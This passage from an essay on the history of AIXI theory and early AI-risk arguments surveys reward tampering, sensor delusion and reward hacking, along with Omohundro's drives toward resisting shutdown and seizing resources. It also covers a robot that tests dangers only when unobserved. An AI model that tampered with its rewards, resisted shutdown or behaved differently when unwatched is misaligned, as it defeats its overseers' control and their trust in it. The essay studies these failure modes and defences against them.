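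Everitt and Hutter's solution combines rewards from people with Dewey's idea of an agent that is uncertain about its goal. A judge sees the true state of the world and sends a reward that reflects that state's true value. The agent treats the rewards it receives as evidence about the judge's utility function. This doesn't help by itself because, as they proved, an unrestricted agent of this kind values every action exactly as an ordinary reward-seeker does.

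Their chess example shows why. The agent can bring about either a neutral result or a loss, and it considers two possible goals:

| Possible goal | Agent's initial belief | Value of neutral result | Value of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing is bad | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| Losing is good | 1/3 | 0 | +1 |

Suppose the agent loses on purpose and alters its sensor to always report +1. A reward of +1 after a loss is possible only if losing is good, so the agent becomes certain of that and values the plan at 1. The neutral result is worth 0, so the unrestricted agent chooses to lose and create false evidence that losing is good.

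Everitt and Hutter prevent this by comparing the reward the agent expects, given everything it knows about its sensors, with the reward it would expect from its beliefs about the goal alone. The agent may take an action only if these two predictions agree in every state the action might lead to. After a loss with the sensor fixed at +1, the first prediction gives +1 a probability of 1 and the second gives it only 1/3, so the rule forbids the plan. Losing without fixing the sensor is still allowed, but its value is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral result.

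The rule lets the agent learn from rewards but not choose what it will learn. Everitt and Hutter compare this with looking for milk in a fridge. Seeing milk should change your beliefs, but deciding to look shouldn't. Deluding yourself is like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

They also explain why the agent shouldn't pursue its best current guess about the goal at each step. Such an agent would foresee that learning would change its guess and lead it to pursue something else later, so it would try to avoid learning.

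The design was tested in a toy world with 20 states, each combining one of five conditions of the world with one of four sensor settings. The ordinary reward-seeker always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at its maximum. The restricted agent chose only from actions that the rule allowed, and under most settings these left the sensor working properly. The designers never had to tell this agent which actions counted as tampering.

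This is the most complete of the proposed solutions, but it covers only a single action followed by a single reward. The agent's two predictions must also agree whenever its sensors are working. The experiment had only ten possible goals, and two states with a reliable sensor were enough to make the predictions match. Everitt and Hutter didn't know whether two priors like Solomonoff's, one over worlds and one over goals, would agree closely enough. The rule also permits some false signals, such as a sensor stuck at 0 in the chess example. The agent has no incentive to choose these, but they could arise by accident or from someone else's tampering.

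Another weakness is the model's assumption that the judge always knows the true value of the result and that a false reward appears only if the agent deliberately interferes. Threatening a judge could count as interference, so the rule might cover part of the danger that Hutter had described in his book. But a judge can also honestly mistake a bad result for a good one. The agent would then learn the mistake as part of its goal, and both predictions would agree. The 2016 design therefore does not answer Wei Dai's 2002 objection, because it still depends on a judge who cannot be fooled.

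## What the best-known early writings on AI risk took from the theory, 2006 to 2016

Most of the people who began to worry about AI between 2006 and 2016 learned about the risk from blog posts, a book chapter, a conference talk or Nick Bostrom's bestselling *Superintelligence*. Few had read a proof about AIXI. A reader can judge how much these writings depend on the compression view by removing the theory from each argument and checking whether the conclusion still follows. This is more useful than looking at citations, because a writer can mention AIXI in passing or use the theory without naming it. Two of Yudkowsky's blog posts openly depend on the theory.

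### Three frames of a falling apple

*That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) imagines a world where the average IQ is 140. The stars begin to flicker, one each second, and each change carries one bit of data. The flickering stops after about seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits. People notice that neighbouring groups of 32 bits are nearly the same, guess that the data forms a picture, and eventually conclude that it shows objects in a space of five dimensions. A second picture, ten years later, shows motion, and a third gives information about acceleration. Long afterwards, the aliens in the pictures, for whom the whole story takes three days, try to teach humanity the word "rock". By then people understand most of the aliens' physics and are guessing at their psychology. The humans pretend to be stupid, talk their way onto the aliens' internet and trick someone into mixing chemicals that assemble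 into tiny machines.

The humans in the story represent an AI, and the aliens represent its programmers. Yudkowsky's moral was that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He wrote that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading theory.

He took his upper limit on learning from Solomonoff induction. On average, each new bit can rule out at most half of the remaining hypotheses, weighted by probability. A theory that takes K bits to specify starts with a probability of about 2^(−K), so in principle roughly K bits of data could make it the most probable. Even if 99 per cent of one alien picture were redundant, the other 42,000 bits could single out a theory whose program is about 5 kilobytes long. This is a good reply to the claim that an AI must be harmless because it has seen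 very little of the world.

Data can favour one theory over another only if the two predict different data. Newton's and Einstein's predictions for a falling apple differ by about one part in a billion, far too little for a webcam to record. The three frames therefore can't favour relativity over Newton's theory, and Yudkowsky claimed only that relativity would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". Solomonoff's predictor considers it even before the first frame, because its prior includes every computable theory. Whether a real machine would consider relativity by the third frame depends on how it searches for theories, which Solomonoff's mathematics doesn't cover.

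The search requires enormous computation. There are about 10^60 programs of 200 bits, and a computer testing 10^18 of them a second would need more than 10^24 times the age of the universe to try them all. Yudkowsky openly described the limit as what someone with infinite computing power could learn, and he repeated in *Solomonoff induction* (2015) that the method requires such power. He argued that a limit can be far above anything familiar, just as a supernova's power is limited but still enormous. But we can't tell from the height of the limit how close a physical machine can get to it.

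One commenter suggested testing the claim by giving AIXItl, or a similar program, a picture of a bent blade of grass or three frames of a moving ball. The reply was that anyone with an AI capable of playing this game had either already solved Friendly AI or was as good as dead. That reply won't persuade someone who doubts such an AI is possible. Running a weaker program on a few frames to see whether it could work out Newton's laws would have been a safe and informative test.

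Another commenter objected that Einstein had a lifetime of rich experience before he did any physics. The people in the story also start with mathematics, code-breaking and the theory of evolution, so they don't learn everything from the flickering stars. They have half a billion years to think during the aliens' three days, which makes them about 60 billion times faster than the aliens. Their victory depends at least as much on speed as on efficient use of data, and the compression view has no special connection to speed.

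### Pascal's mugging

A year earlier, Yudkowsky (2007) had described a case in which relying on the ideal predictor seems to lead to terrible decisions. In *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if he doesn't get it, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation. 3^3 is 27, 3^^3 is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. The number 3^^^^3 is far larger still, yet a short program can compute it.

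Under the universal prior, each extra bit in a hypothesis halves its probability, but a few extra bits can describe a vastly larger number. Suppose the stranger's story takes 1,000 bits without the number of victims, and he says that number is 1 followed by a million zeros. Specifying "a million" takes about 20 bits, so the story has a probability of about 2^(−1020), or 10^(−307). The expected number of deaths is then

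```
10^(−307) × 10^1,000,000 = 10^999,693
```

If he changes "a million" to "a billion", the story needs about 10 more bits and becomes a thousand times less likely, but the number of victims gains 999 million zeros.

Blaise Pascal's original wager offered an infinite reward for believing in God. Yudkowsky thought it was easy to dismiss, because for every god who rewards belief there could be another who punishes it, so the infinite stakes can be treated as cancelling out. Enormous finite stakes, however, cancel only if their probabilities match exactly. Otherwise, the tiny difference that remains determines what the agent does.

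People laugh at the stranger and keep their money. Yudkowsky worried that an AI built on an approximation of Solomonoff induction would pay, and that a philosopher's joke could then matter more to it than the survival of the Earth. He admitted that his own refusal to pay meant he didn't reason in the way he had described, but he couldn't satisfactorily explain why refusing was right.

Some commenters answered that paying the stranger might just as easily cause the deaths as prevent them. Others replied that people keep their word slightly more often than chance, and with stakes this large a slight difference is enough to favor paying. Liars may also prefer bigger numbers because bigger numbers frighten people more, which would make larger threats less credible. That argument helps with muggers, but not with other tiny chances of enormous gains or losses.

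Penalising hypotheses for computing time works better. Under the measure Schmidhuber used for compression, a hypothesis's complexity is its program length plus the logarithm of its running time. A program that simulates N people must run for at least N steps, which divides its probability by at least N. The expected number of deaths then stays tiny however large N is. Yudkowsky called this "a hack that solves the problem" but doubted that it was true. The same penalty would favour the theory that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes less computing than real galaxies.

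Another option is to give claims of huge impact a correspondingly tiny probability. Yudkowsky (2013) pointed out in *Pascal's Muggle* that this would require dismissing even miraculous evidence. If the stranger offers to save 10^(10^100) lives and you give his offer a probability below 1 in 10^(10^100), you should still disbelieve him after he makes a giant figure appear in the sky. Under the universal prior, all the data that Schmidhuber thought a brain could store in a lifetime can raise a probability by a factor of at most about 10^(10^14), which is far too little to make the offer believable.

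### De Blanc's theorem

Yudkowsky had discussed a version of the problem in 2006 with Peter de Blanc, a mathematician at Temple University. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that the difficulty doesn't require a mugger. His agent considers every computable hypothesis that fits its data and gives each one a positive probability. It judges an action by the usual sum:

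```
expected utility = Σ P(hypothesis) × U(outcome if the hypothesis is true)
```

De Blanc showed that if U is computable and has no upper or lower limit, this sum has no finite value for any action the agent hasn't yet tried.

The proof uses a numbered list of all programs. B(n) is the largest output from the first n programs, leaving out those that never finish. No computable function can stay above B forever. If one did, a program could look up its own position in the list, calculate the function's value there and print a larger number, which is a contradiction.

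De Blanc assumed that the hypotheses' probabilities shrink no faster than some computable function. He then turned each record-setting program into a hypothesis that agrees with everything the agent has seen but leads to an outcome whose utility, positive or negative, is at least as large in size as the record number. These utilities grow at least as fast as B, while the probabilities can shrink only at a computable rate, so infinitely many terms in the expected-utility sum are at least 1 in size. If those terms are all positive, the sum is infinite. If some are positive and others negative, the sum may not converge, as with 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …. In both cases, the agent can't use expected utility to compare its options.

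*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the result to agents that, like AIXI, act repeatedly and value their perceptions. De Blanc considered the assumption about perceptions his most questionable, since it is like supposing that people care about their perceptions of their families rather than the families themselves. The theorem wouldn't apply without it, though the problem might return in another form. Designers could also avoid the theorem by excluding some computable hypotheses or choosing a utility function that no program can compute. De Blanc thought the simplest solution was probably to limit utility.

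AIXI already has such a limit. If it can receive at most 1 point of reward per cycle and runs for m cycles, no future is worth more than m points. The theorem is a problem for designers who want a machine to give weight to every life it could save, however many there are.

A limit on value also deals with the mugger. If nothing can be worth more than 1, a threat with a probability of 10^(−307) can change the expected value by at most 10^(−307). But a limit also means that each additional life saved eventually counts for less, and many people would say that the later lives matter just as much. Suppose saving N lives has a value of 1 − 2^(−N/10 billion). The first 10 billion lives are worth 0.5 in total, but after the agent has saved 100 billion, another 10 billion are worth less than 0.0005.

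The universal prior makes Pascal's mugging precise, and de Blanc's proof depends on an agent that gives every computable hypothesis some probability. The basic puzzle requires neither, because anyone who multiplies unlimited values by small probabilities faces a similar problem. Bostrom left out the universal prior when he retold the puzzle for philosophers in 2009.

### The 2008 chapter and its sources

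Yudkowsky's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) brought his argument to an academic audience. He left AIXI out to save space, and his reference list doesn't include Solomonoff, Hutter or Legg. The chapter's only mention of the Swiss group's work is a reference to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which Yudkowsky related to the idea that an AI could prove that changes to its code would preserve its goals.

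Yudkowsky took his warning against imagining AIs as people from evolutionary psychology, especially the work of John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. If an adaptation needs ten genes and each is present in half the population, only one individual in 1,024 will have all ten, so the adaptation can't evolve unless nearly everyone already has most of the genes. Complex mental machinery is therefore much the same in all humans, which makes it easy to forget that an AI need not have any of it. Yudkowsky wrote that two AI designs may have less in common with each other than a person has with a petunia.

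Yudkowsky drew on I. J. Good's 1965 passage about an intelligence explosion and on Enrico Fermi's first nuclear reactor to explain how quickly AI could become dangerous. If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads to 0.9994 further improvements on average, the process stops after about 1,700 improvements. At 1.0006, Fermi's figure for neutrons, it can continue without limit. Solomonoff's 1985 equations also predicted runaway growth, but Yudkowsky started from Good. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Singularity Institute's summary of its case by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, did the same. Yudkowsky also opened a later paper on the economics of an intelligence explosion with Good's passage.

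The compression view may still be an unstated premise of Yudkowsky's argument. He wrote that programmers don't need to know Newton's mechanics to build an AI that discovers the planets' orbits, because the mathematics of Bayesian probability is enough. But an AI that updates on evidence can't find the right theory unless its starting assumptions include that theory and give it a reasonable weight. Solomonoff's prior is the best-known general way to ensure that. Yudkowsky cited the physicist E. T. Jaynes on probability rather than Solomonoff, and Yudkowsky's warning depends only on the assumption that machines will somehow become good at learning.

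The dispute over AIXI may also have influenced a brief remark by Yudkowsky, who told designers not to assume they would control a "reward button", since a more intelligent AI could take it from them. He gave no source or proof, and the point follows from ordinary reasoning about what a reward-seeker would want.

### Omohundro's drives

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro presented "The Basic AI Drives" at the 2008 conference on artificial general intelligence. His example was a chess-playing robot that, without careful design, would resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and take resources from people.

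Steve Omohundro started from economics. In a conference talk, published by his company Self-Aware Systems (2009) as *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives*, he said that a machine has to decide how to weigh conflicting goals, such as playing chess and playing checkers. He appealed to the expected utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, under which an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising the average value of a single function. An agent with inconsistent preferences can lose money. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea might pay a penny for each swap, and after three swaps would have the original drink back and be three pennies poorer.

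The drives follow from asking what helps with almost any goal. A chess-playing robot can't win games while it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that, and more computers would help it win more games. The argument requires an agent that can foresee the results of its actions, whether or not it predicts by finding short programs. The agent must also care about the future, since a program that only rates the current chess position has no reason to avoid being switched off.

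Omohundro also discussed machines that fake success. One of his examples was Eurisko, a 1980s program by Douglas Lenat in which one rule earned credit by adding its name to other rules' discoveries. This was a real case of something close to reward seizure, and it was unrelated to AIXI. In a later paper, Omohundro recommended Hutter's book on AIXI and the standard AI textbook as accounts of rational behaviour.

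### A predictor with a loop around it

The theory played a larger part in the 2012 debate about "tool AI". Karnofsky suggested building a system like Google Maps, which works out a route and shows it to the user but doesn't drive the car. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had asked him whether it would be trivial to turn such a tool into an agent by adding a main loop that used its predictions to maximise some utility function. Karnofsky answered "probably though not definitely". He doubted that a program that could only send packets of data would achieve as much as a healthy person with plenty of money.

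Tallinn's question describes the structure of AIXI, which is Solomonoff's predictor inside a short instruction to choose the best action. Hutter's formula shows that this instruction can be very short, but carrying it out can take a lot of computation. An agent that chooses among ten actions at each of twenty steps has 10^20 sequences to consider. The objection to *That Alien Message* therefore applies here too, although a practical agent could search only a small sample of the plans.

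A LessWrong reader remarked that AIXI with its outputs connected only to a monitor would seem to count as a tool. In his reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky used AIXI as an example of a precisely specified agent, a remark that Hutter later disputed. Yudkowsky's main argument did not depend on AIXI. A program that recommends the best plan must have a way to rank plans, and people may be unable to check a very complicated plan for consequences that the ranking ignores. Google Maps avoids this problem because its users want short journeys and can understand a route.

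Pascal's mugging, a puzzle Yudkowsky had raised about Solomonoff induction, also affected the debate over whether to fund his institute, but on Karnofsky's side. Karnofsky distrusted arguments for donating that relied on vast stakes to make up for weak evidence, and the institute's staff agreed that some of their disagreements with him went back to the mugging.

### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

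GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* described Bostrom's 2014 book as the most detailed argument for a particular risk from AI. Early in the book, Bostrom describes an ideal agent that starts with probabilities favouring simple worlds, updates them on evidence and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. He mentions Kolmogorov complexity as one way to define simplicity. He uses this ideal to explain AI research as a search for computationally feasible shortcuts, but none of his later argument for danger depends on the Kolmogorov definition.

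In discussing machines' motives, Bostrom takes intelligence to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends, so prediction is only one part of it. He defends the orthogonality thesis, that intelligence can serve almost any goal, and develops Omohundro's drives into an argument that many different goals would lead a machine to protect itself and gather resources. AIXI illustrates the thesis well, but Bostrom doesn't need AIXI to defend it, because it is enough that reasoning about means can serve any end.

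He relies on the theory more when he looks for solutions. His chapter on giving a machine good values sets out Daniel Dewey's value learner in formulas adapted from Hutter's, beginning with an agent that maximises the sum of its rewards. Readers could skip the formulas and still follow the warning about a superintelligence with the wrong goal, but they would find it much harder to see exactly how an agent uncertain about its goal differs from one that simply maximises reward.

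### Two research agendas

In MIRI's 2014 research agenda, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein treated Solomonoff induction and AIXI as the best available descriptions of how to learn and act with unlimited computing power, and then asked what those descriptions left out. One problem they raised was how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself. Yudkowsky had also pointed out that programmers can adapt AIXI to maximise any feature of its sense data, but not a feature of the world outside. Other parts of the agenda, such as designing a machine that lets people correct it, don't depend on the theory.

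Yudkowsky (2015) compared AIXI to the perfectly rolling sphere of a physics exercise. Students learn mechanics from it even though no real ball rolls without friction. MIRI's researchers also liked to compare their work with chess. In 1950, decades before Deep Blue beat the world champion, Claude Shannon described how a computer with enough power could play perfectly. One critic of the comparison noted that perfect chess takes an enormous but finite amount of computing, while Solomonoff induction takes an infinite amount. Shannon also explained how to cut the search down to a size a machine could handle, and AIXI had no comparable shortcut.

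Two younger researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, questioned MIRI's plans in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, a transcript published in January 2014. Steinhardt suspected that Yudkowsky didn't trust any statistical guarantee. Yudkowsky answered that he trusted such guarantees within the conditions they covered. If someone draws from the same barrel a thousand times without a failure, the next draw is probably safe too. But ten thousand tests in a simulation followed by one use in the real world aren't draws from the same barrel. Amodei asked whether a neural network for vision would be unsafe inside a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky was fairly comfortable with statistical methods that only formed beliefs, and more worried about parts that chose policies, especially policies for changing the system's own code.

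Amodei and Steinhardt returned to the problem of changed conditions in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), written with Chris Olah and three others. They described five problems, mainly using the example of a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because its goal doesn't mention vases, or do badly in a factory after learning to clean offices. It might find a way to earn reward without cleaning, need more supervision than people can give, or try something dangerous while learning. They presented these as problems in ordinary machine learning, mainly reinforcement learning and statistics, and said little about superintelligence.

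"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) draws on AIXI research mostly in its discussion of cheating, which it calls reward hacking. A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess might switch off its camera, much as an agent might use the delusion box to control what it observes. The paper cites Ring and Orseau's work on the box, along with proposals by Hibbard, Dewey, and Everitt and Hutter for avoiding such behaviour. It also explains reward hacking in terms familiar to engineers. Designers often measure success through imperfect sensors, and a measure that usually goes along with good work can stop doing so once a machine tries hard to maximise it.

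## Faults found in the ideal predictor, 2009 to 2025

In its 2014 agenda, MIRI treated AIXI as an account of ideal intelligence and looked for what it left out. The most obvious omission is AIXI's own body, since its formula puts the agent outside the world. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of research on this problem, compares AIXI to Alexei, a video game player who sees the game only through a screen and affects it only through a controller. Nothing in the game can injure Alexei or change how Alexei thinks. A real AI would run on hardware inside the world it was trying to predict, where other things could break or reprogram it.

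### The anvil problem

Rob Bensinger, who shared Yudkowsky's view of AIXI, set out the difficulty in a March 2014 dialogue on the LessWrong Wiki. Suppose a robot running AIXItl is deciding whether to drop an anvil on its own head. It might predict exactly how the casing will break. But its formula assumes that AIXItl will choose every later action, so the robot can't represent the possibility that the anvil will stop its computation. Bensinger suggested that a robot that had learned about its camera might predict that it would see better without the lens.

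Xia, the imaginary defender of AIXI in the dialogue, suggests cutting the robot's reward whenever it does something dangerous. Bensinger answers that the robot would learn what its trainers consider dangerous, which may not include unusual threats. It would also notice that punishments come only when someone's hand is near the button, and might test the edge of a cliff when nobody was around. Brief punishments wouldn't teach it to expect zero reward forever, so it might jump off to check for a large reward at the bottom.

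Xia then proposes adding a special symbol for death to the programs AIXI considers. Bensinger replies that for any program that reproduces the robot's past and then prints "death", a shorter one reproduces the same past and continues as before. If the rule about death takes 50 extra bits, the longer program starts with less than one part in 10^15 of the shorter one's weight. The robot can't gather direct evidence for the longer program without dying.

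Several commenters thought AIXI could learn enough to protect itself. A program that simulates physics well doesn't need a special rule about anvils, because it will already predict that a smashed camera sends no picture. One LessWrong commenter imagined an agent running on several machines in different places. Each time it lost a machine, it would find it could no longer see or act there, and it could infer what losing all of them would be like. Another pointed out that small children would also maim or kill themselves if their parents didn't watch them. Bensinger accepted that if AIXI could start with no idea of death and eventually form one, his criticism was very wrong.

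The commenters had the better case about the anvil. An agent that receives its reward through a wire can learn that broken wires carry nothing. Bensinger doubted that the agent would predict endless zeros, since every run of zeros in its past had ended, but lost machines that never send another signal would be evidence that some runs don't end. AIXI could then avoid the anvil because it expected no more reward after the anvil fell, even though it wrongly expected to keep choosing actions without receiving any input.

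His criticism is stronger for damage that leaves the wires intact but changes the agent's reasoning. Suppose heat is about to flip a bit in the robot's processor, which will make the robot choose worse actions. AIXI can predict the flipped bit, but its formula always takes the next action from its undamaged calculation, so it calculates no benefit from preventing the damage. The commenter who argued most persistently that Solomonoff induction could learn such facts found this gap by tracing the signals through an imaginary robot, but became unsure again after rereading Hutter's account.

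### Games that require an agent to rewrite itself

Nate Soares looked for games in which this omission would reduce AIXItl's reward. In one, a robot carrying cargo worth $1 meets a trader carrying cargo worth $100. The trader will swap only if it inspects the first eight slots of the robot's memory and finds a simple program that commits the robot to the trade. A short program written for this one game gets the $100 every time, but AIXItl never does, however many times it plays, because it controls the robot's output but can't rewrite the program that produces it.

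In his other game, nobody reads any code. If both players cooperate, each gets 2 points. The robot can get 3 by exploiting a cooperative opponent, but finding out how takes so much computation that the robot gets hot. If the opponent detects heat, it defects and each gets 1. A sensible robot would stop calculating and take the 2 points. AIXItl works through a vast number of programs before every move, so it always runs hot and gets 1.

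A commenter found that AIXItl could win the trading game if the robot treated whole new programs as AIXItl's actions. The robot would back up AIXItl, run the program AIXItl had chosen, and then restore the backup. Whether AIXItl can win therefore depends partly on how engineers connect it to the robot. The commenter admitted that this AIXItl still wouldn't understand that it could die and would have no control over the backup. Without a backup, it would probably overwrite itself with something useless before it learned to do better, although any agent that started out knowing nothing would face the same danger.

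Soares thought a physical AIXItl would be extraordinarily powerful. But he argued against the idea that building AI means finding better and better approximations of AIXI, since even a perfect approximation would lose games that an ordinary self-modifying program could win.

### Putting the agent inside the world

Wei Dai, who had questioned AIXI's reward in 2002, proposed one alternative in 2009. His "updateless" agent works out what would happen in every possible world if its decision procedure gave a particular answer. It would count an anvil destroying its computer as a loss, because fewer future events would then depend on its decisions. Dai suggested in 2014 that this already solved Bensinger's problem, but Yudkowsky thought it solved only part of it. The agent still needs a way to recognise its own calculation inside a world made of atoms, and to work out what to do when someone fits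 it with a new sensor.

The two researchers behind the delusion box went further in 2012. Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, made the agent a part of the world, computed by the same process as everything else. In simplified form, their measure of an agent's value is

```
V(past) = Σ_next P(next | past) × [ weight × utility(past, next) + V(past, next) ]
```

Here "next" is the next state of the part of the world the agent occupies. Unlike AIXI's formula, this one has no maxima, because the world's rules determine what the agent does. The only choice left is which starting program, of at most l bits, the programmers pick.

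They illustrated this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule. The agent begins as a square of cells containing a pattern they called its heart, and it earns 1 point for every step the heart survives. Moving patterns from elsewhere on the grid can destroy the heart. The best starting program is the one expected to keep the heart intact longest, perhaps by learning to dodge. In this framework an agent can predict that people will update its code, which AIXI, AIXItl and Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can't do even in principle.

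The theory guarantees very little. Orseau and Ring noted that for any agent there is a world that detects its code and gives it no reward, while giving every other agent full reward. Their equation describes what programmers want but barely helps them find it.

Researchers at MIRI stayed closer to Hutter's design. In 2015 they gave the agent and its hypothetical worlds access to the same "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may use it too. The agent's hypotheses can then include worlds containing another such agent, which removes the obstacle to modelling the opponent in Yudkowsky's 2003 copy dilemma. Work published in 2016 showed that a program can approximate a suitable oracle ever more closely. The agent still needs unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear what the theory implies about a machine that improves itself.

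### What the 2025 proofs established

The most direct repair of AIXI is to apply Solomonoff's prior to the whole record, including the agent's own actions, so that the agent tries to predict itself along with everything else. For years people had assumed this would fail. Wyeth looked for a solid proof that AIXI can't work as an agent inside its world, found none, and took up the question with Hutter. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they called the repaired agent joint AIXI.

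Joint AIXI can fail to learn even one of the simplest possible worlds, in which the agent outputs 0 or 1 each round and receives the same number as its reward. An adaptation of a 2011 theorem about prediction proves that, for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the reward will match the action. If its confidence keeps returning to only 99 per cent, then after a thousand such rounds the probability it has given to the whole run of rewards is at most 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, and it keeps falling towards zero.

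The original AIXI doesn't have this problem. It gives the rule "reward equals action" some fixed weight at the start, perhaps one in a million. Since the rule is always right, the probability AIXI gives to the rewards can never fall below that weight, whatever the actions are.

Joint AIXI's trouble comes from programs that stop printing, which can make the probabilities of the next bit being 0 or 1 add up to less than 1. If the right bit has a probability of 0.7 and the wrong one 0.001, the missing 0.299 belongs to programs that print nothing more. Dividing both probabilities by their sum raises the right bit's to more than 99.8 per cent. Wyeth and Hutter proved that with this correction, joint AIXI's predictor learns any world without randomness, even if an adversary picks the actions.

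Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose an incomputable sequence of actions, the only kind that can fool the uncorrected predictor, or whether the correction is enough in a world with randomness. The theorems are about predicting observations and rewards, so they neither confirm nor refute what Bensinger said about death and damaged hardware. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* treats joint AIXI as one of a larger family of agents that consider how their own behaviour and the world may be connected, and notes that Wyeth and Hutter were illustrating failures rather than recommending a design.

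Joint AIXI has to assign a probability to actions it can't predict. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy has developed a method called infra-Bayesianism that avoids this by letting an agent keep a set of probability distributions without choosing among them. AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) discusses a stream of bits in which every second bit is hard to predict. A predictor that treats those bits as fair coin tosses is wrong if only a third of them are 1s, but a set of distributions can include both possibilities. Kosoy has used the method to build a theory of agents that are part of the physical world.

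### A bad choice of reference machine

The choice of reference machine can cause a different kind of failure. This choice makes little difference to Solomonoff's predictor in the long run, because changing the machine raises the limit on total errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such guarantee.

Their main example is the "dogmatic prior". Take any routine that a computer could follow, however foolish. Now imagine a world that looks perfectly normal as long as the agent sticks to the routine, but gives zero reward for ever after the first departure from it. Some reference machines give this world a very large weight. Suppose the routine earns a third of the maximum reward and the agent's beliefs are as follows:

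| Hypothesis | Agent's belief | Value of keeping to the routine | Highest possible value of anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departing from the routine leads to hell | 99% | 1/3 | 0 |
| The ordinary universal mixture of worlds | 1% | 1/3 | 1 |

AIXI assigns a value of about 0.33 to following the routine and at most 0.01 to anything else, so it follows the routine. It never learns that the penalty it expects for disobeying isn't real, because the hypotheses with and without the penalty predict the same observations until it disobeys. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the task is to predict bits and the routine gets only every third one right, so AIXI does worse than random guessing.

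A reference machine can cause this even if it differs little from an ordinary one. With the beliefs in the table, a program for the ordinary machine needs only about 7 more bits to run on the biased one. For a passive predictor, those 7 bits lead to a few extra mistakes, which the data soon corrects. But an agent collects its own data, and this one never makes the observation that would correct it. In Bensinger's dialogue, Xia had suggested making AIXI fear hell to keep it away from cliffs. Leike and Hutter showed that such a fear could last forever, and that it could just as easily keep AIXI away from anything useful.

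*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the proof to smaller collections of possible worlds. It pairs each world with a twin that behaves identically until the agent departs from the routine, and the prior gives the twins much more weight than the originals.

A second example, the "indifference prior", concerns an agent with a fixed lifespan of m steps. It uses a machine on which the first m bits of every program scramble the agent's first m actions. All possible scramblings are equally likely, so the agent's choice of actions doesn't change what it should expect, and every action is equally good. Leike and Hutter conceded that this machine is unnatural, because it can't run any program of m bits or fewer.

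These results undermine the measure of intelligence that Legg and Hutter had derived from AIXI. AIXI gets the top score if the test uses the same reference machine as the agent. If AIXI uses a dogmatic machine and the test uses an ordinary one, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter titled this result "Some AIXIs are Stupid". The test can also be biased against AIXI. If it gives nearly all its weight to a world where AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven, AIXI scores almost 0 and any agent that starts differently scores almost 1. If the test uses a suitable machine, an agent that always does nothing scores within a tiny margin of the highest score any agent can get.

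Hutter's other guarantee was that no agent can match AIXI in every environment and beat it in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that this is true of every agent, because for each one there are environments that reward exactly what it does and punish everything else. The guarantee therefore doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other agent. They concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, and that no remaining optimality result for it was both meaningful and independent of the reference machine.

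The obvious remedy is to find a natural machine, but nobody has found one. An attempt in 2010 sought a fair weighting of all universal machines based on how easily they can simulate one another, but it ended with a proof that no such weighting exists. Requiring the machine to be close to a standard one still leaves the choice of standard open.

AIXI still learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it doesn't explore enough to discover that other actions would have been better. Designers can add exploration, and one modified agent eventually does nearly as well as possible, on average, whichever reference machine it uses. It does this partly by trying actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to be damaging or dangerous. It can also meet the standard by falling into a trap, since after that even the best possible agent could do no better. For a machine acting in the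 real world, adding this exploration could do more harm than leaving it out.

The result also weakens some of the safety argument. Whether AIXI seizes its reward depends on what it believes will happen if it tries, and a prior that is dogmatic about honest work would stop it as long as the work brought reasonably high reward. This does not help an engineer, who would have to specify honest work precisely enough to build a prior around it. But claims about what AIXI would do need to specify which prior it has.

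### Reasoners inside short programs

Leike and Hutter deliberately chose priors that would cause problems. In a 2016 blog post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that an ordinary universal prior might be dangerous too, because of what some of its programs contain.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes one way people might use the ideal predictor. A person in a sealed room thinks about a question for a year and then types an answer. At the start of the year, people outside feed the predictor data from their sensors, have it predict the answer, and act on the prediction immediately. They hope the prediction will come from a program that simulates our universe and reads off what the person types. The universal prior ignores running time, so such a program can be short, but it also has to specify where in the universe to find the typing.

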